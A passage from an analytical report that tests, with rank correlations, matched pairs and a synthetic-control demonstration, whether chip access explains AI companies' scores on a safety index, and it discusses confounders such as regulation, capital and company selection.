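| Anthropic | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Meta | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| xAI | 5 | 7 | 4 |
| Alibaba | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 7 | 8 | 1 |
| Z.ai | 8 | 5 | 9 |
| Mistral | 9 | 9 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 20. With n companies, the formula is:

rank correlation = 1 − (6 × sum of squared differences) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

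1 − (6 × 20) ÷ (9 × 80) ≈ 0.83

This correlation is strong, and it depends little on the guessed order of the last four companies. The 24 possible orders give correlations between 0.67 and 0.90. Leaving out xAI, which fits the chip explanation worst, raises the correlation only to 0.86.

Most of the 0.83 correlation comes from the gap between two groups. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have the most compute and the highest scores. The correlation is 0.40 among those four companies and 0.30 among the other five.

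Looking only at American companies keeps the country the same. The squared differences for the five add up to 6:

1 − (6 × 6) ÷ (5 × 24) = 0.70

Removing one company can change this result substantially. The correlation rises to 1, an exact match, without Anthropic and falls to 0.40 without xAI. With all five companies, 14 of the 120 possible orders would agree with the compute ranking at least this well, so a correlation of 0.70 or more would occur by chance about 12 percent of the time.

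Comparing the three Chinese companies is even less informative. The correlation between compute and safety score is −0.5 if DeepSeek has more compute than Z.ai and +0.5 if it has less, and nobody has published figures that show which company has more. The correlation is just as sensitive to small changes in the scores. If Alibaba had scored 0.02 points higher, it would have overtaken Z.ai, and the −0.5 would have become +0.5.

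### What else American labs have

The five American companies hold the top five places for compute, so a ranking by compute is nearly a ranking by country. Whether a company is American has, on its own, a correlation of 0.69 with the scores. Any other difference between American labs and the rest could therefore produce much of the 0.83 correlation.

Regulation is one such difference. The index's reviewers wrote that each of the three Chinese companies' ratings mostly reflects Chinese regulation rather than the company's own safety leadership. The five American companies published or updated safety frameworks as legal deadlines in the United States and the European Union approached. A small American lab would have faced some of the same pressure without having many chips. But Mistral works under European law and still came last, so regulation can't explain everything either.

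Capital also confounds the comparison. In 2025 Anthropic spent $2.9 billion on staff and other non-compute costs, about 12 times Z.ai's rate. Even if staffing caused the difference in scores, the scores would still correlate with compute.

The age of the company may also matter, because young companies have had less time to write policies and hire specialists. The three companies that got an F, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI, all started in 2023. If three of the nine companies had been given an F at random, the chance of picking these three would be 1 in 84. But it is easy to find a pattern like this by searching for one among nine companies, and Anthropic, founded only two years earlier, has the highest score.

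Whether a company answered the questionnaire fits the scores better than any of these. The five companies that answered, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai, are also the five highest scorers. The chance of that happening at random is 1 in 126. Answering takes some staff time but no chips. It probably raises a company's score, and careful companies are probably also more willing to answer.

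With nine companies, researchers can't adjust for country, capital, age and openness at once, because there would be almost as many explanations as companies and several would fit the data equally well.

### Matched pairs

A better design compares two labs that are alike in every relevant way except their chips. MiniMax and Z.ai look promising because both listed their shares in January 2026 and had to publish detailed accounts. The figures below are monthly averages from Epoch AI's breakdown of those accounts.

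| Company | Period | Compute per month | Staff per month | Revenue per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | First half of 2025 | $32 million | $12 million | $4.5 million |
| MiniMax | First nine months of 2025 | $20 million | $5.3 million | $5.9 million |

Z.ai spent 1.6 times as much as MiniMax on compute, but also more than twice as much on staff. If Z.ai turned out to have better safety practice, we couldn't tell from the accounts whether the compute or the staff was responsible. The companies also have different customers. Wu and colleagues found that MiniMax earned 73 percent of its 2025 revenue abroad, mostly from consumer apps, while Z.ai earned less than 10 percent abroad and got most of its revenue from running models on its customers' own machines. Z.ai also seeks business from government agencies and state-owned companies, which may ask for different safeguards than users of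 a companion app would.

According to Z.ai's accounts, about 95 percent of its compute spending went on research and development and only 5 percent on serving customers. So in early 2025, at least, paying customers weren't using up the chips that a safety team might have wanted. One percent of the research budget would have been about $1.8 million over six months, enough for a lot of testing.

Moonshot and Z.ai are a closer match. Both are Beijing start-ups that publish weights and compete to have the top Chinese model. Neither is poor for a start-up, and *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, by Tech Buzz China, reports that investors valued Moonshot at $35 billion in its latest funding round. Moonshot relied heavily on Nvidia chips overseas, whereas Z.ai had built systems with Huawei and apparently rented fewer chips abroad.

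If access to good chips improved safeguards, Moonshot's should have been better than Zhipu's before the November 2026 rule. But in the American government's tests, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 refused more hacking requests than Moonshot's Kimi K3. This is only one pair, the tests weren't identical, and Moonshot may have had fewer chips overall despite its better access to the best ones. It is still the only matched comparison with published results for both labs, and it doesn't favour the chip explanation.

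Comparisons are also difficult because Chinese labs share a supply of compute. Wu and colleagues point out that start-ups can rent it from the cloud businesses of Alibaba and ByteDance. If Alibaba loses overseas chips and keeps more of its domestic ones for itself, its cloud customers will also lose compute, including any lab that researchers had chosen as the unaffected one in a pair.

### Using unequal access to overseas computing

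Researchers could also rank all the Chinese labs by how much compute they rented abroad before the November rule, since the labs face the same Chinese regulations but rented widely different amounts. The data are incomplete, but ChinaTalk's estimate of China's rented compute includes ranges for clusters that ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba use in Southeast Asia. Its author published the calculations, so a rough ranking of those three is possible now.

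Of the three, only Alibaba is in the index. Its score of 0.87 is higher than the average of Z.ai and DeepSeek (about 0.68) but slightly lower than Z.ai's own score. The labs also chose whether to rent. A company that could find the money, lawyers and foreign partners for a data centre in Malaysia probably also had the managers to run a safety programme, so the ranking would partly measure how well organised each company is.

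### A weighted comparison group

When no single unaffected company is a good match, researchers can compare the affected company with a weighted average of several. They choose the weights so that the average resembles the affected company before the rule, then check whether the two differ afterwards. Economists call this average a synthetic control.

The index allows a small demonstration. Z.ai scored 1.12 in December 2025, Meta 1.10 and xAI 1.17. A mixture of five parts Meta and two parts xAI matches Z.ai exactly:

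(5 × 1.10 + 2 × 1.17) ÷ 7 = 1.12

In July the same mixture scored:

(5 × 1.32 + 2 × 0.65) ÷ 7 ≈ 1.13

Z.ai scored 0.88, about 0.25 points less than its stand-in. No new chip rule explains the gap, so it suggests how large the method's error can be. The method doesn't work for Alibaba and DeepSeek, which scored 0.98 and 1.02 in December, because no weighted average of 1.10 and 1.17 is that low. Including Mistral might have lowered the average enough, but it has no December score.

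Such a group would naturally include developers outside China that publish weights, such as Meta, Mistral, Nvidia and the Allen Institute for AI, an American nonprofit that makes the Olmo models. Researchers could test these developers' older models themselves instead of relying on the index. Because all of these developers publish weights, the comparison would miss any effect that chip scarcity has on safety practice by leading labs to release their models openly.

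Labs may also leave the group for their own reasons. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes how Meta, once the best-known defender of open models, began backing away from them. If Meta's later models aren't available to download, the group will lose one of its largest members halfway through the study.

Mistral may be loosening its safeguards as Chinese labs tighten theirs. On 6 October 2026, Mistral announced its Large 4 model and promised to publish the weights at the end of the month. Martin Gerke reports in *Large 4* that the model is meant to refuse security-related requests much less often than closed models do, which could help people who analyse malware. Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot were reducing their models' hacking abilities that autumn. Compared with a group that includes Mistral, the Chinese labs would appear to have become more careful just as the remote-access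 rule took effect. Mistral's product decisions and Beijing's draft export ban would explain that difference better than chips would.

Mistral says it trained Large 4 on 3,800 Nvidia Blackwell chips, more than ten times the number that would take an overseas data centre over the November rule's limit. A Chinese start-up renting enough chips abroad for the same training run would now need its provider to have a licence, while Mistral only needs enough money.

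### Which companies get rated

The index leaves out Moonshot, ByteDance, Tencent and MiniMax. The institute chose its nine companies based on a leaderboard of model quality on 11 April 2026, continued investment in frontier systems, and representation of North America, Europe and Asia. DeepSeek had no model near the top then, but the institute kept it for one more edition. If DeepSeek drops out next time and no other Chinese company replaces it, the index will cover two Chinese companies, and any rank correlation across them will be 1 or −1 unless they tie.

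Choosing companies by the quality of their models also distorts the comparison. Suppose that quality is the sum of chips and skill, and that a company needs 10 points to get into the index. A company with 8 points of chips needs only 2 points of skill, but one with 4 points of chips needs 6. The chip-poor companies that get in are therefore unusually skilled. If skill also helps with safety, they will be more careful than chip-poor companies generally are, and the index will understate how much chip scarcity harms safety. The index could instead overstate the harm if some chip-poor companies got in by skipping safety work.

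The American government's tests and Gray Swan's tracker both cover Moonshot, but they measure how models behave, whereas the index grades companies. Concordia AI's review of ten major Chinese companies counts those that publish safety evaluations, so it doesn't give a score comparable to the index's.

The institute names several related projects. SaferAI, a research nonprofit, ranks companies by their published safety frameworks. Its ranking can't distinguish between Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai, because none of them has published one. AI Lab Watch was last updated in September 2025, according to the institute, so it is too old to serve as a baseline for the November 2026 rule. Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how open companies are about their models, which depends more on their willingness to publish than on their chips.

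The most practical solution may be for another group of reviewers to grade the missing companies (Moonshot, ByteDance, Tencent and MiniMax) with the institute's method, filling in its published evidence sheets and questionnaire for each. They should also regrade Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai without looking at the July grades. If they were, say, 0.3 points stricter on these three, they could correct the other four grades by the same amount.

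Seven Chinese companies would make a much better test than three. With three, the rankings by compute and score would match perfectly by chance one time in six. With seven, a rank correlation of about 0.71 or higher would occur by chance less than 5 percent of the time. Researchers would still need to rank the seven companies by compute, and they currently can't tell whether DeepSeek has more chips than Z.ai.
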